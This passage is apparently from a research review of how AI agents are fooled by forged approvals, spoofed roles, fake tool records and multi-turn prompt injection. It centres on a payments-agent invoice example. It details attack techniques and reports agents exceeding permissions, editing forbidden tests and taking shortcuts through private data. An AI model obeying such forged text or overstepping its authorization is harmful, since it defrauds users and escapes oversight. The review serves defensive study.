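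When a stranger writes that the user approved something, the claim visibly comes from the stranger, and the agent can doubt it. A quoted approval seems to come directly from the user. It has her name above it and sounds like her, and such quotes are nearly always genuine in ordinary correspondence, because email programs copy the previous message below a reply. But the sender controls the entire email, including the quoted text, so the quote comes from the stranger just as the bare claim does. The agent attributed each passage to the person named above it, when it should have attributed all of them to whoever sent the email. It also couldn't check the quote, because it could only send emails, not search the user's sent mail for the original.

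The agent compared the quoted permission with the requested action and twice found that the wording didn't quite justify sending. This would have been the right check on a genuine document, but when the document is forged, it shows the attacker what to correct. A thief writing to the payments agent could learn in the same way to paste a forged email from the finance director into the ticket instead of just reporting that she had agreed.

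A bare claim of approval can even weaken an attack. In another test, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told the attacking model not to invent any permission and to rely on arguments, such as the harm that a delay would cause. These attacks rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6. They had a 79.0% success rate against GPT-5.2, but the attacker kept inventing permission, so the researchers treat that figure as illustrative. In one run, an urgent request brought the agent close to sending a reply. When the attacker later claimed that the user had set up an arrangement for such replies, the agent became more guarded and flagged the claim as unverified.

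### Permission that spreads to a second request

An agent can also extend a permission too far when nobody has lied about it. In a further experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had an agent work for a manager who allowed it to do certain internal tasks for a colleague. The colleague forwarded an email from an outside contact and made two requests in the same thread. One was for a permitted task, such as creating a ticket. The other was to send the outside contact a message the manager hadn't approved, such as one confirming a commitment to a vendor or telling a recruiter what someone was paid. The 100 scenarios covered 50 professional fields, and the agent had to work out from the email addresses who was an outsider.

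All three models nearly always completed the permitted task. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote to the outsider in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. Nobody had forged anything or argued for an exception. The models seem to have handled both requests because they arrived together.

Some of these cases are debatable, since the manager had neither allowed nor forbidden outside messages and might have welcomed a routine one. In a second condition, she added that any communication with outsiders needed her sign-off. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 then stopped writing to outsiders, and the rate for GPT-5.2 fell to 12%.

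This is good evidence for stating limits explicitly, as the clerk did with her $10,000 rule. However, no email in the experiment claimed that the manager had signed off. An agent given a rule that requires a sign-off waits for one, and in the invoice case the attacker supplied a false one. The drop to zero shows that a clear condition can stop two of these models when it is plainly unmet, but they might still accept a false report that someone had met it.

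### Familiar senders and matching records

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents far more context than the email agent above, which saw one message and had little to compare it with. The study used OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's computer and can access their files and email. Each test had a simulated workplace of 50 to 60 files and a conversation of 64 turns. The agent worked normally until turns 46 to 48, when it encountered the attack in an email, a web page or a skill file. The benchmark has 120 cases, 40 for each channel, in software, finance, healthcare, law and system administration.

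Emails that appeared to come from trusted colleagues succeeded in 45.0% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 55.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60.0% with Kimi K2.5, 67.5% with DeepSeek V3 and 75.0% with GPT-5.1. The researchers ran each case three times and took the majority result. They had discarded designs that failed during development, so these rates don't represent fraudulent emails in general. When Sonnet 4.6 ran in other agent software, its rate rose to 58.3% on one system and 62.5% on another, so a company can't assume that a model tested in one product will behave the same way in its own.

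Much of the email's effect depended on who appeared to have sent it. In eight cases with Sonnet 4.6, each containing five planted confidential values, the agent disclosed all 40 when the files referred to colleagues by name. When the researchers replaced the names with job titles and changed nothing else, it disclosed 19. Wei and colleagues conclude that the agent relies on verifying identity, though "recognizing" might be more accurate than "verifying", because the agent had only found that the name on the email also appeared in the user's files. Anyone who knows who works at the company can put a matching name on an email.

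The sender's rank mattered less than one might expect. Sonnet 4.6 gave confidential settings to an apparent treasurer who asked for them as part of a routine cross-check, but not to an apparent chief financial officer. The researchers infer that the agent's decision depends on whether the sender would plausibly make the request, and that impersonating a close colleague works better than impersonating an executive. That may be right, but the executive's request was also broader, and the researchers found elsewhere that vague requests tend to fail even from senior people, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the sender from that of the wording. In the invoice case, the attacker can impersonate someone who is both senior and likely to make the request, because the finance director routinely approves large payments.

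The agent could also check facts against each other. While developing the finance cases, Wei and colleagues tried an email that appeared to come from the treasurer and gave a changed routing number, the code that identifies a receiving bank. The agent compared the number with five other sources in the workplace, found that they agreed with each other but not with the email, and flagged the message as a likely fraud. Planting one file containing the false number did not persuade the agent, because it noticed that the file conflicted with the other sources. It accepted the number only when five sources, including meeting notes and an audit record, contained it.

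The researchers describe this sequence in their account of how they designed the attacks, and they give no success rate for it. The version that worked also needed an attacker who could alter several kinds of record, although the paper's threat model gives the attacker only one channel. Still, the sequence shows that matching records are strong evidence when different people wrote them independently, but poor evidence when one person could edit them all.

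The payments agent can catch the new bank details more easily than the false approval, because the company already has an account on file for the supplier to compare them with. Until the director decides, there is no record of her decision for a false approval to contradict, so an agent that checked only for conflicts between its sources would find none.

Wei and colleagues compared three cases in which Sonnet 4.6 read a fake compliance alert on a web page. Two alerts told it to change a record. It investigated and rejected both, though in one case it repeated the attacker's value in its warning, which the researchers counted as a partial failure. The third alert only stated that an identifier didn't match the live system. The agent accepted this and described the mismatch as a serious obstacle in a document for a vice-president. The researchers conclude that commands trigger the model's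 defences and statements bypass them. This explanation fits the approval note well, but it is based on three cases with different content, and reporting a discrepancy is much less serious than paying an invoice.

Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials to an unauthorised address or carried out a destructive action in the cases designed to make it do so, while GPT-5.1 did both in about 60% of them. So a model may be easy to fool about what belongs in a report and still resist some high-impact actions. This result may not extend to payments, because paying suppliers is a normal part of the job and deleting production files usually isn't.

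Wei and colleagues also shortened the conversation in eight finance cases. Attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 50.0% of the time with 10 turns and 77.5% with 64, while attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded 75.0% and 95.0% of the time. Wei and colleagues think a longer conversation makes the agent more familiar with the team and its procedures, and so more likely to trust messages that fit them. But the increase may also come partly from the number of chances to disclose something. The full conversation ends with 16 turns in which the user asks for documents, and a 10-turn version can't contain as many requests.

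### Strangers in a group chat

Some systems present an attacker's message as the user's, so the attacker doesn't need to claim anyone's approval. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw on a virtual machine with working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts that they controlled. They ran 169 attacks on each of five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5, GPT-5.3-Codex, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks' goals included transferring cryptocurrency, switching off the firewall and sending a summary of private emails to an outsider.

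Without the defence that the paper also tests, the overall success rate of the attacks ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the fifteen attacks that were plain requests from another member of a WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack group all worked on every model. The attacker's account had never been paired with the agent and couldn't message it privately.

All five models failed every time, so the cause was probably something they shared. Zhao and colleagues found it in OpenClaw's code. The software attaches a role to each piece of text it gives the model. It marked tool results as such, but it gave messages from anyone in the group the same "user" role as messages from the owner. A separate restriction limited some tools to the owner, but it didn't stop strangers from influencing what the model decided to do. A model with better judgement would be of limited help,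 because the software gave strangers' messages the wrong label before the model read them. If the clerk's agent took part in a chat that included suppliers, a supplier could claim that the director had given approval, and the model would receive the claim as though it came from the clerk.

In the same benchmark, one technique invents a trail of completed reviews, and another falsely claims that the user approved the action before the agent's context was reset. Both appear in emails, local files and public web pages. Attacks through email succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, 6.0% against Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, 12.0% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20.0% against GPT-5.3-Codex, with 50 cases per model. These figures combine ten techniques, and the paper gives no separate rate for the ones that invent an approval. Such rates would have been very rough anyway, because each technique had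 only five email cases per model and no repeated runs. The messages also ordered the agent to carry out the action, so they are closer to commands with a false approval attached than to the note in the ticket.

The rates for email are much lower than those Wei and colleagues found, although both teams used OpenClaw. The choice of models can't explain the whole gap, because Kimi K2.5's rate was 60.0% in the earlier study and 6.0% in this one. The attacks also differed, because Wei and colleagues made theirs fit the agent's existing task, for example by having it include one more value in a report. An email that asks for a cryptocurrency transfer in the middle of ordinary correspondence is easier to recognise as out of place. If this helps explain the gap, the payments agent is at greater risk, because the false approval concerns a payment already on its list.

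### Claimed authority against a standing rule

Unlike these experiments, *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) gave agents a firm rule and then told them that someone in authority had lifted the rule. It tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on seven software repair tasks. Each task contained a real bug and a faulty test that no correct repair could pass. The standing instructions forbade changing the tests. In one condition, the first user message included a statement, signed as coming from a principal, that the agent had permission to edit them for this task. Nothing authenticated the statement, and the standing instructions hadn't changed.

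Zhang varied the standing instructions and the tools. The strict instructions explicitly placed the tests outside the agent's scope. The other instructions came from an existing benchmark and told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test. The limited tools let the agent change a file only by writing a formal patch, while the open tools gave it a command line and a text editor. The table shows the number of runs with the false authorisation in which the agent edited the tests.

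| Model | Strict rule, limited tools | Strict rule, open tools | Benchmark rule, limited tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 7 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 5 |

Gemini undid its one edit on the next turn. The models broke the rule in 3 of the 52 runs with the false authorisation. They never broke it in the other 150 runs of the main experiment, in some of which the agent learned that another agent had edited the tests and gone unpunished. The claim of authority therefore seems to have had an effect that a bad example didn't. The size of that effect is very uncertain, because there were only three edits and the runs repeated the same seven tasks.

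The models also differed in how they resisted. Fable questioned where the authorisation came from. Under the strict rule it referred the problem to a human in all 13 runs, which is what a company would want from an agent that can't verify an approval. Under the benchmark rule it simply stopped. Gemini tended to treat the claim as an attempted deception and refuse. Sol came closest to accepting the claim. With open tools, it seriously considered the edit in five of seven runs and made it in two. With limited tools, it considered the edit once and declined. Sol may have made the edit more often with open tools because editing was easier, but those tools also let it do more in general, so Zhang doesn't claim that ease was the cause.

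These low rates are encouraging, but the task is easier than the payments agent's in one important way. Zhang's rule made no exception for approval, so an agent could reject the claim just because a user message can't override its standing instructions, without deciding whether the claim was true. The clerk's rule makes an exception for approval, so the payments agent has to judge whether the director really agreed.

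Zhang's agents also saw the claim at the start, before they had declined to do anything. Wei and colleagues' agents had done 45 turns of ordinary work, but they hadn't already held back the action the attacker wanted. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's adaptive test, the attacker learned from each refusal, but the agent in the published examples showed no memory of having refused. The payments agent, by contrast, has its own report that the $48,000 invoice is on hold because the approval is missing. That report could make it more careful, since the agent had looked for an approval and found none. Or it could make the note in the ticket more convincing, because the agent was waiting for an approval.

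## Experiments with forged senders, user turns and tool records

In the group chats that Zhao and colleagues tested, the software labeled strangers' messages as the user's before the model read them. Even when the software correctly labels a ticket as a tool result, an attacker can imitate other labels inside the ticket. A false approval may then look like a message from the clerk or an answer from the payment system.

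### How the context marks its sources

The host joins the session's messages into the single sequence of tokens that the model reads. It follows a fixed layout called a chat template, which labels each message with a role such as user, assistant or tool. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, explain that modern templates mark where each message starts and ends with special tokens that only the template can produce. If a stranger types the characters of such a marker into a ticket, the software converts them into several ordinary tokens, which the model can in principle tell apart from the real one. To find out who sent a passage, a model would only have to go back to the last special token and read the role next to it, which even a tiny two-layer network could do.

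Special tokens separate one message from the next, but not the parts within a message. A tool result that lists five emails is one message, so only ordinary punctuation separates each sender's address from the text the sender wrote. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls the address trusted data, because the mail service fills it in, and the body untrusted data, because the sender controls it. Likewise, in the payments agent's ticket, the ticketing system fills in the name of the account that posted the note, and whoever uses that account writes the text.

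An ordinary program reads a list of emails with a parser, which follows exact rules. If an email body contains a punctuation mark that could end a field, the tool alters the mark slightly so that the parser treats it as text. A language model has only learned what such lists usually look like, so it may treat anything that resembles the start of a new email as a new email. Choi and colleagues planted imitation records in tool results and asked models questions such as who had written the first comment. They tried five kinds of punctuation on GPT-5.2, including unrelated symbols that no parser would accept, and the model gave the attacker's answer in 35.8% to 43.3% of cases. The completeness of the forged record mattered more than its punctuation. Across six models, complete records succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for stray fields.

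### Why models misjudge who is speaking

Models don't seem to rely much on special tokens, even though these should make whole messages harder to forge. Edelman and colleagues attribute this to training. In ordinary conversations, users write short requests, tools return structured data, and the special tokens match the sender. A model can follow any of these clues and still get every training example right, so training doesn't particularly favor the one that an attacker can't forge.

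To learn which cues models use, the researchers put misleading passages into conversations and asked them whether a given snippet came from a tool. Imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but content in the style of another role hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with the content than with the markers. According to Edelman and colleagues, *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested how 14 open-weight models handle conflicting instructions and also found that different models follow different cues.

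They then trained one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to resist misleading content. It learned this well, but its accuracy against a few kinds of imitation marker rose only to 36.2%, and it still failed against imitations of its own template. Training against imitation markers didn't help with misleading content. A developer who trains a model on known forgeries may therefore leave it just as weak against others.

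The best peer-reviewed evidence comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which found that sounding like a user had much the same effect inside a model as being marked as one. The researchers placed identical web text inside the markings of five roles and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Since the text never varied, the probe could learn only the effect of the markings. They then put user messages from 200 real conversations inside a tool's markings. On the four models they tested, the probe still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

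This internal confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues hid a fixed command to upload a private file in web pages, varied the text around it, and ran 1,000 attempts. The agent complied in 2% of the attempts with the lowest user scores and 70% of those with the highest. The framings that raised the score most all declared that the command came from the user, so an attacker's claim about who is speaking can change how the model processes the text that follows. Some framings may also have been more persuasive for other reasons, but the pattern held among framings that declared the same role. All four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently.

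An attacker can also imitate the agent's own reasoning. In another test, Ye and colleagues hid a fake user command in a web page. The command alone succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on every model but one, where it succeeded in 26%. Adding forged reasoning that justified the command raised the rates to between 56% and 70%. In a separate test with harmful questions, absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). The models don't seem to have evaluated the justifications, presumably because they treated the forged reasoning as a conclusion they had already reached.

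### Forged user turns

In *ChatInject*, also a peer-reviewed paper, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how much forged markings add to an attack. They planted commands in tool results, either as plain text or in an imitation of the target model's chat template. They also planted an invented seven-turn conversation in which the user made the attacker's action an extra request and the assistant agreed. The table gives average success rates for six open-weight models on two benchmarks.

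| Text in the tool result | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Command, plain | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| Command, forged markings | 45.9% | 32.1% |
| Invented conversation, plain | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| Invented conversation, forged markings | 52.3% | 39.0% |

Of these, the invented conversation most closely resembles a false approval. On InjecAgent, it did worse than a bare command unless forged markings made it look like part of the session. On AgentDojo, it helped even in plain text, but much of the average comes from one model, Qwen-3, at 60.9%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

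Newer models still act on forged user turns. Edelman and colleagues gave several of them the same malicious tasks, once as a real request from the user and once as a forged user turn inside a tool result. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks for the real user and 29.7% for the forged one, and GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% and 47.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest relative drop, from 34.8% to 22.0%. When the task was harmless, such as forwarding an email, the forged turn succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). The study is a preprint, and it let the attacker insert any characters into the tool result unaltered, although some real tools would remove or change them.

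Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person company, isolated the effect of the label in a small test that he posted on the forum LessWrong without peer review. He added a sentence to a weather tool's output instructing the model to drop the user's question and reply with a meaningless phrase. Claude Opus 5 complied in 0 of 6 trials, but in 6 of 6 when he sent the same text as a user turn. The model thus treated the two sources differently, as it should. But when Fisher left the sentence in the tool result and put imitation markers around it, the model complied in 2 of 6 trials with generic markers and 5 of 6 with markers in another company's format.

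Even with only six trials, the difference between 0 of 6 and 6 of 6 is convincing, but the difference between 0 of 6 and 2 of 6 could be chance. A model that complied a third of the time would still score 0 of 6 in about one test in eleven.

### Requests that fit the user's task

Fisher ran a little over 5,000 trials on 42 models, and some trials varied the request in the planted text. Requests to add a phrase to the model's answer succeeded in 85 of 96 trials (88.5%). Calm requests to give the phrase in place of the answer succeeded in 33 of 96 (34.4%), and aggressive ones in 37 of 96 (38.5%). Each figure pools six trials per model. Fisher concludes that models readily follow a planted request they can combine with the user's task and resist one that requires them to abandon it.

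That is plausible, but the test doesn't fully establish it. The compatible request was presented as a note from the system, and the calm replacing request wasn't, so the label may explain part of the gap. Adding a meaningless phrase is also harmless, so a model may see no reason to refuse. Some models also recognised the test. One version of Qwen3.5 identified the injection in 62 of 86 trials and complied in 39, and Fisher reports that it was reasoning about what the grader wanted. He also found and corrected four scoring and design errors.

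His refund test is closer to the invoice case. A support agent was allowed to issue refunds only when a ticket justified them, and one ticket contained an instruction to refund $500. The agent issued the refund in 34 of 144 trials (23.6%), and 12 of the 16 models did so at least once. The wording made a large difference. A calm note presented as coming from the system succeeded in 24 of 48 trials, a message that openly overrode the refund policy in 9, and a polite aside in 1. The requested refund was the same in all three, so an instruction's fit with the agent's task can't be enough by itself to make it succeed. Fisher suggests that the overriding message failed more often because it was explicit about breaking the rules. He didn't test a false approval, which would present the rules as satisfied.

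### Data that the agent takes for granted

In an attack that Choi and colleagues call agent data injection, the model mistakes the attacker's text for trusted data and carries on with the user's task. The text doesn't need to ask the agent to do anything. The researchers published three attacks on working products in July 2026.

| Forged item | What the user asked for | What the agent did | Products affected |
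|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier of a button | A summary of product reviews | Clicked the purchase button | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser |
| Author of a comment | The fix recommended by a project's maintainer | Ran a stranger's command | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Record of a completed tool call | A code review, then a merge if the code was safe | Merged code it had not read | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |

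The first attack works because browser agents refer to page elements by identifiers. A planted review described a button for reading more text and gave it the identifier of the real purchase button. ChatGPT Atlas resisted this attack because it generates random identifiers that the attacker couldn't predict.

The forged author is more like the case of the finance director's approval. The user had sensibly told the agent to follow only the maintainer, just as the clerk made the payment depend on the director, and the attacker forged the maintainer's name. In the email experiments, the forged permission was a message quoted in the body, whereas here the name appears to come from the service that runs the discussion. Choi and colleagues also got ChatGPT and Claude to name a forged sender when the user asked who had written an email.

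The success rates come from benchmarks, not from these products. Forged web page elements fooled the six models in 33.3% to 100% of cases. In a fuller test of an agent running on GPT-5.2 with no added defences, the 108 attacks that used forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time, while the 935 that used planted commands succeeded 0.2% of the time. Some of the successful attacks caused wrong answers rather than harmful actions, and the test covered only one model. The attacker also has to know the format in which the agent receives its data. This is easy to find out for open-source software and harder when a company formats the data on its own servers.

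Most of the products asked the user for confirmation, but this didn't stop the attacks. Claude in Chrome said only that it was about to click an element, without saying which one. The coding agents gave reasons that sounded sensible but were based on the forged data. A user who agreed gave a real approval, but for something other than what the agent then did.

The researchers reported the attack to the developers before publishing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that the three companies had confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team had not heard of any fix, either released or planned. The Hacker News knew of no public report that criminals had used the attack.

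### A forged record of a completed check

The code review attack targeted an agent that normally reads a description of a change, fetches the code and examines it. The attacker put a fake record of the fetch in the description, with harmless code as the result. The agent treated this record as its own fetch, approved the harmless code and merged the malicious code.

A forgery like this matters most against an agent that checks for approvals. A careless payments agent would pay as soon as it read the note in the ticket, so the thief wouldn't need to forge anything else. A careful agent that looked for an approval in the payment system in turn 1 and found none would look again after reading the note in turn 3, and would discover the fraud. But if the ticket also contains a convincing record of this second lookup, showing an approval, the agent may conclude that it has already checked.

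The genuine "no" in turn 1 is consistent with the forged "yes" that follows, because the director could have approved the payment in between. An agent that rightly prefers the newer result will therefore prefer the forged one. The genuine lookup also leaves a real record in the context that the forged one can resemble. But it might remind the agent that approvals need checking and lead it to repeat the lookup. Choi and colleagues' experiment can't show whether an earlier lookup helps or hinders the forgery, because their agent had not examined the code before it saw the forged record.

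The host executes every tool call, so its log would contain only the lookup from turn 1. But the model decides from its context, which also contains the forged tool record.

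## Experiments that follow the agent over many turns

When the payments agent opens the ticket in turn 3, its context already contains a rule, a hold and a turn of unrelated work. Researchers have found that such a history can protect the agent or make it easier to mislead, depending on what the earlier turns contain and whether the attacker is the user or someone else whose text the agent reads.

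### Earlier requests that show where permission ends

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's 300 scenarios provide the clearest evidence that history can help. In each scenario, a series of permitted requests ends with one that goes too far, though the user never states what is off limits. The last request calls for a different type of action with a similar level of risk in 82 scenarios, and for a riskier one in 89. In the other 129, it calls for the agent to destroy data, leak it or impersonate somebody. The table shows how often each model carried out the last request, with and without the permitted requests before it.

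| Model | No earlier requests | After one to ten legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

When the last request fell within the permission, the models carried it out in 91.6% to 95.0% of cases without a history and in 93.0% to 94.0% with one, so they hadn't simply become less willing to act. Sonnet 4.6 cut its unauthorised actions by about three quarters with almost no loss of useful work. The other two models improved much less and still exceeded the permission in about a quarter of cases.

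Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think that the earlier requests show the agent what a loosely worded permission covers. That is plausible, though the last request may also have stood out because it differed from the ones before it. Neither mechanism would help the payments agent much. The clerk has already stated her limit, so the agent doesn't need examples to clarify it. The agent has also just paid four supplier invoices, so paying a fifth would continue the pattern. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's scenarios, nobody claimed that the user had approved the extra request.

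Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that someone who shapes the early interactions could lead the agent to assume a wider permission than the user gave, and later exploit that assumption. A dishonest supplier might do this with a series of small, odd requests that the agent has no strong reason to refuse. If the agent keeps a memory of these interactions, the effect could outlast the session.

### Attacks that the agent never reaches

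Attacks that arrive late in a task also seem to work less often, though mostly for a mundane reason. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) gave an agent 20 office tasks that each needed three tool calls. Rashidi planted a command in the result of one call and varied which call it was. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the attack succeeded in 60% of runs at the first call, 20% at the second, 10% at the third, and none at the fourth or fifth.

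These figures alone suggest that an agent becomes harder to divert as it works, but the breakdown of the 20 runs at each position suggests another explanation. The last column is calculated from Rashidi's counts.

| Call with the planted command | Agent obeyed | Agent resisted | Agent stopped before that call | Obeyed, among runs that got that far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 | 12 of 18 (67%) |
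| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0 of 1 |

Between the first call and the second, the overall success rate fell by two thirds, but among runs that reached the relevant call it fell only from 67% to 57%. Most of the agents had finished before they could read the command, which Rashidi also considers the main reason for the decline. The zeros at the fourth and fifth calls are almost uninformative because a normal run ended after three.

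The 29% success rate at the third call might reflect some real resistance, but it comes from only seven runs. In one of the two successes, the agent skipped ahead and made the call with the planted command first, so the command didn't come late. Rashidi also counted an agent as having seen the command if it made enough tool calls of any kind, so some agents counted as resisting may never have seen it. A newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, never obeyed the command at any position, partly because it made few tool calls, so its results can't show a trend.

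Rashidi points out that in these short tasks, cleaning only the first tool result would have stopped 67% of the successful attacks. This would be a poor defense for the payments agent, which reads the forged note near the end of its work. The agent is also unlikely to stop before reaching the note, because the clerk has asked it to go through the tickets.

### Harm spread over several requests

The evidence that longer sessions are more dangerous comes largely from experiments in which the user is the attacker. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built the MT-AgentRisk benchmark from 365 harmful tasks for agents that work with files, databases, websites and a command line. Each task has two versions with the same outcome. One is a single request, and the other is a series of two to seven requests that each seem acceptable alone. A language model wrote the longer versions,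 and the researchers reviewed every one.

All six models completed more of the harmful tasks in the longer version, by an average of 16 percentage points. The increase ranged from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 27.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek's rate had little room to rise because it already completed about 80% of the single requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate rose from about 45% to 72%, mainly because it refused less often. The same model's rate rose even more, from 39% to 93%, when four security experts who had never seen the benchmark split 100 harmful tasks by hand.

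Because both versions lead to the same outcome, this is good evidence that the longer form makes refusal less likely. The size of the effect is less certain, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 88% of the longer versions on 100 tasks that the paper describes as randomly sampled, but only 72% of them on the full set. Random sampling would rarely produce a gap that wide.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the number of turns. Only 30.4% of the longer versions split the harm into smaller steps. In the other 69.6%, one turn hides the whole harmful content behind a harmless name or inside a container for a later turn to use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69.4% of the split tasks and 73.2% of the disguised ones, a difference well within the margin of error, so disguise may matter as much as length.

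A smaller test comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation length. Li and colleagues took 70 of the tasks and inserted, between the original turns, simple requests that did nothing to advance the attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more of the harmful tasks as the number of turns grew. When the extra turns instead divided the harmful task more finely, the rate rose further, from 14.3% to 58.6% at ten turns. In the invoice case, the clerk's request for a list of expiring contracts is also an unrelated turn. It has no bearing on whether the director approved the payment, but the result for unrelated requests suggests that it could still make the agent less careful.

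MT-AgentRisk lengthened conversations with unrelated requests that gave the attacker no extra opportunities, unlike the longer conversations that Wei and colleagues tested. The test with unrelated requests is therefore better evidence about the effect of length itself, though it covered only one model.

These results are hard to apply to the invoice, mainly because the attacker in these experiments is the user. The agent is supposed to do what its user asks, and it fails when it doesn't notice that the requests add up to something harmful. The clerk's requests are harmless, even taken together. In *HAICOSYSTEM*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that the user's intentions made a large difference in about 8,700 simulated conversations. Malicious users talked agents into harmful actions, while honest ones helped them avoid mistakes by supplying information. The conversations revealed up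 to three times as many safety risks as tests with fixed single prompts. All the models are now old, but honest users can probably still help, since the agent can ask the clerk about the note each time she returns to the conversation.

### Injections that build up over a session

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested long attacks by outsiders, which are closer to the forged note. In one type, the attacker plants text in several tool results. Each piece gives the agent a reason to take an intermediate step, until the harmful action seems to follow from the user's request. The comparison was a standard one-shot attack, a single message telling the agent to put the attacker's task first. The table gives the success rates.

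| Model | One-shot attack | Long attack | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.08% | 21.5% | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 17.4 |
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

The long attack did better than the one-shot attack on five of the six models, with a tenfold increase for GPT-5.1, but the two attacks differ in more than length. The one-shot attack used a fixed template, whereas a language model wrote the long attack and revised it in response to what the agent did. The long attack also had up to five turns to succeed.

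The extra chances could account for a good part of the difference. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For GPT-5.1, five attempts at 2.08% each would give about 10%, nearly half of the 21.5% that Jiang and colleagues measured. For GPT-4o, five attempts at 62.5% each would give 99%, well above the measured 79.9%. This calculation treats attempts on the same task as independent, but an agent that resists once will often resist again, so it is only a rough guide. Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of turns and found that extra turns helped the attacker more than extra rounds of revision. However, each extra turn also adds hostile text, so this result doesn't show that an agent becomes more trusting as a session goes on.

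The same arithmetic applies when comparing rates across studies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. It counts each attempt separately and gives success rates of 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model. Even at 0.5%, at least one of a hundred independent attempts would succeed about 39% of the time. *Helpful to a Fault*, a study of malicious users, avoids some of this confusion by measuring how many turns pass before an agent first goes wrong. It too reports that agents completed substantially more illicit tasks over several turns than from single prompts.

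Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both attacks in the table completely, yet it had the largest increase of any model in MT-AgentRisk. The most likely reason is that the attacks in the table came through tool results, while the requests in MT-AgentRisk came from the user. Jiang and colleagues also tested malicious users who requested a chain of individually harmless tool calls, a technique from *STAC* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 73.3% of the harmful tasks for these users, close to its 72% in MT-AgentRisk. A model can evidently be wary of commands in tool results and still be led into harmful actions by a series of requests from its user. This makes forged user turns more worrying, since the model may extend the same trust to an outsider who can pass as the user.

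### Overreach with no attacker

Agents sometimes exceed their permission while pursuing the user's goal, even when no attacker is involved, which complicates every experiment that counts unauthorised actions. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call this authorization drift in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. In their example, a user asks for a draft of a follow-up email. The contact record the agent already has is enough to write one, but the agent also looks through private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

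Cao and colleagues' Authorization Drift Benchmark contains 648 tasks in seven fields. Each task has a permitted route that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut that the agent has no permission to take. They tested 13 models and recorded drift whenever an agent made a forbidden tool call. The table shows five of the models. A clean success is a run in which the agent completed the task without drifting.

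| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The most capable models drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick rarely drifted, but it also rarely finished the work. Ministral-3-14B had the most clean successes of the 13 models, although it completed fewer tasks than the strongest ones. At least one run ended in a clean success for 86.18% of the tasks analysed, so most of these tasks could be completed without breaking the limits.

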